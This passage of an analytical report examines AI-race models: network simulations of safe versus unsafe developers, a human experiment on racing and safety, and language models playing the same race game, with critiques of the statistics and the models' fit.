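In a well-mixed population, fixing 10 percent of developers to one strategy had very little effect on the others. The researchers suggest that a noticeable effect would require a much lower β. In a short race with a risk below 0.67, unsafe developers earn more than safe ones no matter how many of their rivals are safe, so developers who follow payoffs have no reason to join a committed safe minority.

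Safe developers have far more influence in long races. One safe developer (0.1 percent of the network) in the largest hub was enough to make the whole population safe in most runs. This happened at a risk of 0.3, where playing safe is better for developers, and also at 0.1, where it is worse.

The payoffs explain the difference between long and short races. In a long race with frequent detection, a safe hub surrounded by unsafe rivals earns 2.0 from each of them, more than they earn per race, so it clearly outperforms them from the start. In a short race, the same hub loses every race and earns 1.8 per round from each rival. At a risk of 0.5, an unsafe developer with two links, one to this hub and one to another unsafe developer, earns a total of 114. The hub needs 64 unsafe rivals to match that, and only the largest hubs have so many. Safe hubs in short races therefore depend on starting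 with some safe rivals or on enough other hubs being safe.

In the dilemma zone, a hub committed to safety loses prizes to its unsafe rivals while it waits for them to change. It cannot give up or go bankrupt in the simulation, but a real company that lost most of its races might do either. A regulator would therefore have to require it by law to stay safe or compensate it for its losses.

### Safe hubs with extra speed or money

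In the study's supplement, the researchers also accelerated or funded safe hubs in short races on the clustered network, as a government might do for a chosen company. They committed a random 10 percent of the high-degree developers to safety, which is a much smaller group than the best-connected 10 percent of the whole network. If "high degree" means the same as elsewhere in the study, there are only about ten such developers, and 10 percent of them is a single company.

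An accelerated hub received sB/W on top of its ordinary payoff, with s = 2, which comes to 200 in a race of 100 rounds. A funded hub received an extra 10 million, enough for every neighbour that compared itself with the hub to copy it.

The gains were very slight throughout. Funding worked better when the risk of disaster was low and acceleration worked better when it was high, but neither settled the race. The researchers conclude that such a small minority can't remove the tension between individual and collective interests.

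Extra payoff adds little because a safe hub with 30 safe rivals already has a total of 1,530, while most of its neighbours have totals of a few hundred or less. At β = 1, the probability that these neighbours copy the hub is already close to 1. The extra payoff makes a difference only when the neighbour is another hub. Even then, a hub can influence only developers linked to it, and those that copy it go back to earning ordinary payoffs, which their other neighbours can beat.

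It is harder to explain why acceleration does better than funding at high risk. The hub's own strategy is fixed, so both kinds of help matter only by raising the payoff that neighbours compare with their own. A neighbour is at least as likely to copy a hub with 10 million extra as one with 200 extra, so funding should do at least as well at any risk. There may be an indirect effect, because newly safe developers also enrich the unsafe hubs they compete with. But the supplement illustrates these tests with typical runs instead of averages over many runs, so the small difference may be chance and is only weak evidence that speed and money suit different levels of risk.

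The test is also less informative about speed than its name suggests. The supplement describes a bonus to the hub's payoff and no change to who wins its races. An accelerated hub still moves at speed 1 and loses the prize to an unsafe rival. The table compares this with a hub that has a base speed of v = 2 and would therefore win while playing SAFE. It shows one race between a SAFE hub and an UNSAFE rival with s = 1.5, a disaster risk of 0.5 and a detection probability of 0.5.

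| Type of SAFE hub | Hub's payoff from the race | Unsafe rival's payoff from the race |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.8 | 75.6 |
| Accelerated, as in the study | 1.8, plus a bonus of 200 on its total | 75.6 |
| Twice as fast (v = 2) | 202.1 | 0.4 |

A genuinely fast hub with 50 unsafe rivals would earn a total of about 10,100, compared with 290 for the accelerated one. More importantly, the fast hub removes the reward for skipping safety. Its rival earns 0.4 from their race as an unsafe developer and would earn 0.3 as a safe one, so the race gives it almost no reason to prefer either strategy. In the study, by contrast, unsafe neighbours still win easily against an accelerated hub and earn 75.6 from it.

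### Many rivals and high speed are separate advantages

The study's abstract suggests that governance may benefit from inequality among firms and nations, but the inequality it models is in the number of rivals. Two developers at the same level of safety always tie, whether one of them has 70 other rivals or one. Hubs, the developers with many rivals, are influential because others see their large total payoffs and copy them, whereas a developer with a high base speed wins races that others lose. A start-up with one excellent product may be fast and have few rivals, and a conglomerate that sells dozens of mediocre products may be slow and have many.

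Unequal speeds and unequal numbers of rivals can also push safety in opposite directions, so we can't infer the effect of faster developers from simulations of better-connected ones. In the leader-and-laggard example, a small permanent advantage of v = 1.2 made both developers less safe at risks of 0.8 and 0.9, where equally fast developers would be safe. A scale-free network has no such effect at those risks, since the dilemma zone ends at 0.78.

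The cited evidence that real networks are unequal comes from work on collaboration between firms and co-authorship among scientists, whereas the links in the model are races between rivals. Firms with many partners may also have many rivals, but this evidence does not establish that. The model also assumes that developers copy exactly those they compete with, although a small company could easily imitate a famous one in another market.

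Each link between developers is a separate race with its own prize of 10,000, so a network of 1,000 developers holds about 2,000 races. This suits an industry with many specialised products, but it is a poor model of a race for one dominant technology, in which all the developers compete with each other for a single prize. If five developers were in such a race, each would be linked to the other four, so the network would have no hubs.

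A model that combined unequal links with unequal speeds would need several additions.

- Each developer would have a base speed as well as a number of links, and the modeller would have to vary how closely the two go together. Fast hubs, slow hubs and fast developers on the margins are all plausible.
- The payoff from each race would depend on both developers' speeds, so one payoff table for the whole network would no longer do.
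- Hubs would have to divide their resources. A company with ten times the usual capacity and 70 races would run each at a seventh of the normal speed, and might lose even to a careful small rival.
- Copying would have to separate strategy from speed.
- A disaster in one race would have to be able to affect the others. The published sum lets a hub lose its gains in one race and keep the rest. If any disaster ruined the whole company, an unsafe hub with ten races and a risk of 0.5 in each would survive about once in 1,000 times.

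The copying rule alone could change the result. At a risk of 0.6, a leader with v = 2 prefers SAFE and its slow rival prefers UNSAFE. If the leader were a hub and slow developers compared total payoffs, they would copy its safe play and earn less than before. The network would look safer only because they had misjudged why the hub was doing well. At a risk of 0.2, the same hub would prefer UNSAFE, and other developers would copy that instead.

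Several later evolutionary models add new kinds of actors instead of links between developers. For example, *Trust AI Regulation?* adds users and regulators, and *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can investigate either developers or regulators. No developer has more rivals than another in these two models, or in the race models of Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

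The network study suggests that policymakers could make networks more unequal, for example by changing who is linked to whom or who can see what. That would be risky, because the result depends on developers copying the largest rival instead of the one that earns the most per race, on the race being short, and on a disaster risk well above the bottom of the dilemma zone. Requiring the existing hubs to be safe relies on fewer of these assumptions, and it also protects the people an accident at a large company would affect.

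## Experiments with people and language models

Evolutionary models make assumptions about how developers choose between speed and safety. Two studies from 2026 observed such choices directly. In July, Fernández Domingos and Han reported an experiment in which pairs of people played a short AI race for money. In August, they and colleagues in Vietnam published *Humans Are More Diverse*, in which language models played the same race and races among three to five companies.

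### The race that people played

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform that finds participants for research. Of these, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs.

Each participant represented a company, which moved 1 step in a SAFE round and 1.5 steps in an UNSAFE round. The round payoffs were those of the baseline without detection, so UNSAFE earned 1.4 units more than SAFE whatever the rival did. The race could end after any round from the fifth onwards. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got half each.

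Only winners and tied winners risked a setback, which wiped out their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of UNSAFE rounds, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment.

The player who is furthest ahead when the race ends wins, whether the lead is half a step or four steps. The players' speed does not affect when the race ends. Since everyone has the same options, the gap in steps between two players is always half the difference in their numbers of UNSAFE moves. A player can therefore fall behind only by playing SAFE more often than the rival.

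### Two predictions that failed

In May 2024, before collecting any data, the researchers publicly registered their hypotheses. They expected safer play at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also expected people who accept risk in a gambling task to play UNSAFE at a different rate from others. In that task, held before the race, each participant picked one of six coin flips, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a gamble paying either 2 or 70.

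Neither hypothesis held. From round 2 on, participants chose UNSAFE 55.8 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 60 percent and 56.4 percent of the time at 90 percent. The difference over all rounds had a p-value of 1 after correction for multiple comparisons. Choices in the gambling task were not significantly related to choices in the race.

The missing effect of risk is a problem for the theory because the evolutionary model predicts the largest change between these two risk levels. The predictions below come from the model as reconstructed in *Humans Are More Diverse*, at its reference settings of a selection strength of 2 and a mutation rate of 2 percent.

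| Maximum risk | Predicted share of UNSAFE choices | People, from round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent treatment to their original plan after the first wave of data. Many people in that wave had opened with UNSAFE and then responded to their rivals, so they revised their model. The revised model predicted clearer differences at a lower risk, and they collected new data to test this. People did play UNSAFE more often at 10 percent than at 60 percent (p = 0.027) or 90 percent (p = 0.016). This counts in the model's favour because the prediction came before the data.

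But the researchers ran the three treatments one after another over 13 months, and the groups differed. South Africans made up 69 percent of the analysed participants in the 10 percent treatment, 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment and 43 percent in the 90 percent treatment. In regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and gambling choices, the differences between treatments are no longer significant.

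### What predicted unsafe play

After rejecting both hypotheses, the researchers fitted logistic regressions to the 2,888 decisions made from round 2 onwards to explore what else might explain people's choices. In these regressions, a one-unit increase in a variable with coefficient x multiplies the odds of UNSAFE play by e^x, where the odds are the chance of UNSAFE divided by the chance of SAFE.

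The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose UNSAFE. In the simplest regression that includes it, the coefficient is 0.863 (p < 0.001). This means that a player who would choose UNSAFE half the time after the rival played SAFE would choose it about 70 percent of the time after the rival played UNSAFE. In the fullest regression, which lets the variables interact, the coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002) for a player whose own last move was SAFE. People who opened with UNSAFE also tended to play it more often later, but this association is only marginally significant once the regression includes the last round's events.

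In the preregistered analysis, which assigns each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the coefficient for the rival's last move drops to 0.282 (p = 0.057). The player's own last move becomes the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of −0.620 (p < 0.001), so people tended to alternate between safe and unsafe moves. Fernández Domingos and Han describe this as matching their main regression, but in that regression a player's own last move has almost no association with the next one.

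The discrepancy arises because some pairs may be less careful than others. The rival's last move then predicts a player's next move even when neither responds to the other. Giving each pair its own level removes this false signal, but probably also removes part of the real response, because players who copy each other's UNSAFE moves become a careless pair. The size of the response is therefore uncertain, though both analyses give it the same sign.

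None of these regressions fits the data well. The fullest one scores 0.04 on a common measure of fit, where values of 0.2 to 0.4 are excellent.

### Does falling behind lead people to skip safety?

The experiment's main result is that falling behind drives unsafe development, but support for it depends on which regression is used. In the table, a positive coefficient means players who are ahead choose UNSAFE more often, and a negative one means players who are behind do.

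| Regression | Coefficient per step of lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| No interactions | +0.106 | between 0.05 and 0.1 |
| No interactions, controls for the first move | +0.065 | not significant |
| Interactions | −0.238 | 0.113 |
| Interactions, controls for the first move | −0.296 | 0.048 |
| Preregistered analysis | −0.286 | 0.064 |

In the two regressions without interactions, a lead is associated with slightly more unsafe play, contrary to the headline result. The negative coefficients in the last three rows apply only when both players chose SAFE in the previous round. In the fullest regression, the coefficient on a lead increases by 0.466 (p = 0.011) after a player's own UNSAFE move, making it positive.

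The next table combines that regression's published coefficients for each possible last round. The combined figures were calculated for this report and have no margins of error.

| Last round: own move, rival's move | Odds of UNSAFE when level, relative to SAFE, SAFE | Change in those odds per step of lead |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, SAFE | 1 | −26% |
| SAFE, UNSAFE | 1.8 | −8% |
| UNSAFE, SAFE | 0.8 | +19% |
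| UNSAFE, UNSAFE | 2.3 | +23% |

After a round in which both played SAFE, someone who would play UNSAFE half the time when level would do so about 57 percent of the time when one step behind and 43 percent when one step ahead. This difference is moderate, and the evidence for it is one p-value just below 0.05 among many exploratory results. The rival's last move had a larger effect, especially when the player's own last move was UNSAFE. In that case, an UNSAFE move by the rival created no gap between them, which suggests that people were mainly responding in kind and less often trying to catch up.

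The way the race works may hide part of a real effect, however. If half of all players always chose SAFE and the other half always chose UNSAFE, the UNSAFE player would lead in every mixed pair, and a regression would show that leading goes with unsafe play even though nobody was reacting to anything. Fixed habits therefore push the coefficient upwards, and controlling for the first move only partly corrects for this. Adding that control does shift the coefficient towards the headline claim in both pairs of regressions. People who fall behind may therefore react more strongly than the regressions show.

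*Humans Are More Diverse* separately analyzes the same data and also finds that position plays a secondary role. The researchers trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict people's moves. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the inputs' total contribution to the predictions, and the gap between the players accounted for 14 percent. However, the forest predicted individual moves only slightly better than chance.

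The researchers interpret the reaction of trailing players as fear of falling behind. The payoffs could also explain it without fear, because only winners can suffer a setback. Suppose a race ends after nine rounds, and a player who is safely ahead has earned about 110 units, including the prize. One extra UNSAFE move brings this player 1.4 units of income and raises the setback risk by a ninth of its maximum. The added risk reduces expected earnings by about 7 units if the maximum is 60 percent and 11 if it is 90 percent. A player who is a full step behind in the last round gains the same 1.4 units without risking a setback, since one move cannot bring a win or a tie.

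A trailing player who understands the rules should skip safety more readily than a leader, whatever either feels. If trailing players skip safety out of fear, the remedy would be to reduce the pressure of the race, as Fernández Domingos and Han recommend. If they skip it because losers aren't penalized for accidents, it would make more sense to penalize losers for the accidents they cause.

### The four-strategy model and its fit

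The researchers interpreted their findings with the four-strategy evolutionary model. They call the strategy that opens with UNSAFE and then copies its rival "Conditionally Antisocial Safe". A shorter name is "conditionally unsafe".

A conditionally unsafe player opens with UNSAFE and then copies its rival's previous move. This strategy does very well against careful rivals. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, its expected payoff against an always safe player is about 102 units, compared with only 49 for an always unsafe player. But when two conditionally unsafe players meet, both play UNSAFE until the race ends, and each has an expected payoff of only 27. When a conditionally unsafe player meets a conditionally safe one, the two swap moves every round because each copies what the other has just done.

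With strong selection, the most common strategy changes from always unsafe to conditionally unsafe when the maximum risk reaches about 20 percent, and to conditionally safe at about 60 percent. The share of UNSAFE moves stays very high between these two levels because conditionally unsafe developers mostly meet each other, and then it falls sharply to zero.

The experiment's 60 percent treatment lies almost exactly on the second of these transitions. If everyone else is conditionally unsafe, the rules of the game imply an expected payoff of 27.2 units for a conditionally unsafe player and about 26.6 for a conditionally safe newcomer. The model's 98 percent prediction for this treatment depends on that difference of about half a unit, worth around one penny to a participant.

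The reference settings do not match the data, so the researchers fixed the mutation rate at 5 percent and found the best fit at a selection strength of 0.01, which is 1/200 of the reference value. At that strength, a developer has only a 62 percent chance of copying a rival that earned 50 units more. In the fitted model, the treatments differ in the same direction as in the data, and the 10 percent treatment is further from the other two than they are from each other.

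Fitting the model to people's choices is a weak test of the theory. If developers ignored payoffs, the model would predict exactly 50 percent UNSAFE play at every risk level, because the four strategies form two mirror-image pairs. People's rates were between 56 and 64 percent, so the model only has to depart slightly from 50 percent to match them. It also has two adjustable parameters and only three observed medians to match, and the researchers chose its strategies after seeing how people played.

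The researchers acknowledge that none of the four strategies responds to race position. Their data suggest that some people switch to UNSAFE once they are far enough behind, but the researchers left this rule out to keep the model simple. They treat the two conditional strategies as rough substitutes for it.

In a two-player race between equally capable players, copying the rival's last move produces the same play as responding to position, as long as nobody makes a mistake. A conditionally safe player opens with SAFE and then always copies the rival. This player is half a step behind whenever the rival has just played UNSAFE and level otherwise, and so plays UNSAFE exactly when behind. A conditionally unsafe player opens with UNSAFE and then copies. This player is level whenever the rival has just played UNSAFE and half a step ahead otherwise, and so plays UNSAFE unless ahead.

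The model therefore cannot show whether developers skip safety because a rival did so or because they are behind. The experiment can, because people don't follow such rules perfectly. The two explanations are easiest to tell apart in rounds where both players have just chosen SAFE but a gap remains from earlier. A player who only copies the rival would choose SAFE again whatever the gap, while one who wants to catch up would choose UNSAFE if behind. The effect of −0.296 in the fullest regression, the only significant result for the headline claim, comes from these rounds.

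The two rules would also lead to different choices if one player were permanently slower. That player would keep falling further behind even while both chose SAFE, so it would play UNSAFE in every round if it responded to position but return to SAFE if it copied its rival.

### What other contests show about laggards

Fernández Domingos and Han note that few experiments let people choose a risky option that also moves them ahead in a repeated race. Economists have mostly studied laggards in contests over effort, where being behind often discourages people.

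Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired people in races to reach a fixed level of knowledge first. In each round, players chose no, low or high investment, and high investment cost more than three times as much as low. The researchers set whether players started ahead, behind or level. Players invested the most when level, less when ahead and the least when behind. This agrees with the theory for that game, in which a player two or more steps behind gives up and the leader then invests only a little.

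The followers in Kassab and Xie's patent race slowed down, whereas the laggards in the AI race experiment chose the faster option somewhat more often, at least after a safe round. The difference in costs can explain this. Effort in the patent race costs money that a losing player never gets back. In the AI race, UNSAFE pays more in every round, and only winners bear its cost. A laggard that had to pay for extra speed, for example by buying more computing power, might behave more like the patent race followers.

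Assigning starting positions also has the advantage of ensuring that the players who begin behind are not simply the more cautious ones. In the AI race experiment, by contrast, everyone started level, and players fell behind through their own choices.

Klein and Schmutzler (2021), in *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, compared contests with repeated small prizes and contests with one large prize for overall performance. With repeated prizes, laggards tried harder than leaders who had made the same effort in the first period, which the researchers call a revenge effect. With a single prize, being behind intimidated laggards. An AI race with one decisive prize resembles the single-prize contest, while a market that rewards each new product resembles the repeated-prize contest.

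Kassab and Xie summarise two other experiments. In one from 2002, leaders in a patent race did not invest more than followers, although the theory predicted they would. In one from 2018, stronger competition between products increased research spending by firms that were level with their rivals and reduced it by laggards. Overall, these studies don't support a general rule that people who fall behind speed up.

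### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* covers seven language models in the two-player race: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Five of the seven are from their makers' smaller, cheaper lines. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, ten at each risk level. In every round it received a description of the state of the race and returned a move. A program applied the rules and kept score.

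The researchers compared the models' choices in the first five rounds of these races with those of 340 people. People chose UNSAFE 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73 to 83 percent for the Gemini models.

The models also responded differently to the risk. The table gives the share of UNSAFE choices at each maximum risk for the five models whose results the researchers report in full. Each figure for a language model comes from only ten races.

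| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People, from round 2 | 64% | 56% | 56% |

The Gemini models played UNSAFE less often as the risk rose, as the theory predicts, but the change was far less sharp than predicted. The OpenAI models showed no steady response to risk. Claude Opus 5 came closest to a clean switch, playing UNSAFE almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

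The language model's overall UNSAFE rate of 33 percent suggests that it also played SAFE at a maximum risk of 60 percent. If so, it chose what was best for both copies together. Two players who always play UNSAFE expect 61 units each at the lowest risk, slightly more than the 59 that two safe players expect, but only 27 at a risk of 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. The evolutionary model predicts nearly universal UNSAFE play at 60 percent, because a player in a safe pair gains by switching to UNSAFE. A simple rule of accepting small risks and refusing large ones would produce the same moves, so the result does not show that the language model worked out the joint payoffs.

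People varied much more than any single model did. The researchers grouped the races by their sequence of moves and positions and found 11 common patterns, all of which people produced. In contrast, 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fitted three mostly safe patterns. A simple classifier identified who had played a given race 39 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. It recognised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 97 percent of cases but people in only 33 percent, because different people resembled different models.

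The average rate of UNSAFE choices can therefore mislead. GPT-5.4-nano chose UNSAFE almost exactly as often as people did, yet more than half of its races matched none of the common patterns. The rival's last move, the best predictor for people, accounted for only 7 percent of the contributions to predictions of its moves.

### How language models respond to gaps

The two-player races show little about how models react to falling behind, because each model played a copy of itself. If both copies usually make the same move, a gap rarely opens between them. The gap contributed nothing to a random forest's predictions for Claude Opus 5 and 4 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.

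The gap was the largest contributor for GPT-5-nano, at 44 percent, but the forest did no better than guessing at distinguishing that model's rare UNSAFE moves from its SAFE ones. Among the models whose moves the forest predicted well, the gap contributed most for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at 27 percent. These percentages don't show whether the model took more risks when ahead or when behind.

Claude Sonnet 5 looks most like people on this measure, since the rival's last move accounted for 51 percent of its total. The researchers warn against reading a similar figure for Claude Opus 5 as reciprocity. Both copies of that model respond to the risk level in the same way, so the rival's last move adds no information beyond the risk level. Races between different models, or races with assigned head starts like those of Kassab and Xie, would separate these influences.

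Larger races provide more evidence on position, though only the two OpenAI models played them. They played 180 races among three, four or five companies. GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate rises steadily with the number of rivals.

The researchers caution that the number of companies also changes the payoffs and the length of the prompt. The market is worth 4 units per round however many companies share it. If all are SAFE, each company earns 0.33 units per round after paying for safety in a race of three, earns nothing in a race of four, and loses 0.2 in a race of five. A company in a larger race might therefore skip safety because it loses money on it rather than because it has more rivals to outrun.

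The next table shows how often each model chose UNSAFE from each position in these races. A company tied for first counts as a leader, and a company counts as trailing only if it was last on its own.

| Position | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | 19.7% | 83.6% |
| In the middle | 30.4% | 84.8% |
| Trailing | 33.1% | 86.5% |

GPT-5.4-nano played almost the same way in every position. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was not in front, which resembles the main result of the human experiment. Part of this difference may come from how leaders are defined. In a race where nobody has yet played UNSAFE, all companies tie and all count as leaders. These races therefore contribute only leaders, most of whom play SAFE, while trailing companies appear only in races where someone has already played UNSAFE. The gap in the table could arise even if no company reacted to its position.

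The pattern for GPT-5-nano also reversed when the researchers assigned it one of six executive personalities, ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. With the two most cautious, leaders again played UNSAFE less often than trailing companies (6 percent against 12 percent). With the two boldest, leaders played it more often (63 percent against 50 percent). The researchers suspect the pattern reversed because companies that habitually skip safety take the lead by doing so, which might also explain the reversal in the human data.

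The descriptions had a much larger effect than position did. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of UNSAFE choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk preference had almost no correlation with unsafe play (−0.015). However, a person's risk preference is not equivalent to a model's description, because the preference was measured from choices among gambles, while the description works as an instruction.

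### Whether the models followed the game

A language model can return a valid move without working out where it stands in the race. The researchers tested for this, but only with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba that is not one of the seven. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly and could always look up the payoff for a single round. But it correctly reconstructed the state of a race only 37 percent of the time, updated that state after a move 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs 17 percent of the time.

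Larger models would probably do better, but the study did not test them this way. This matters most for conclusions about position, since a model that has lost track of the score cannot react to being behind. People had to pass a comprehension test before playing and saw their progress on screen every round.

The small model's play also changed when the researchers presented the same game differently. Giving it a card with the correct arithmetic for the current round raised its share of UNSAFE choices from 52 to 61 percent but barely changed its average payoff. In another test, the researchers replaced the words SAFE and UNSAFE with the letters P and Q and told the same game through eight stories. The choice of story changed the model's share of UNSAFE choices by up to 34 percentage points when P stood for SAFE, but made no difference when Q did.
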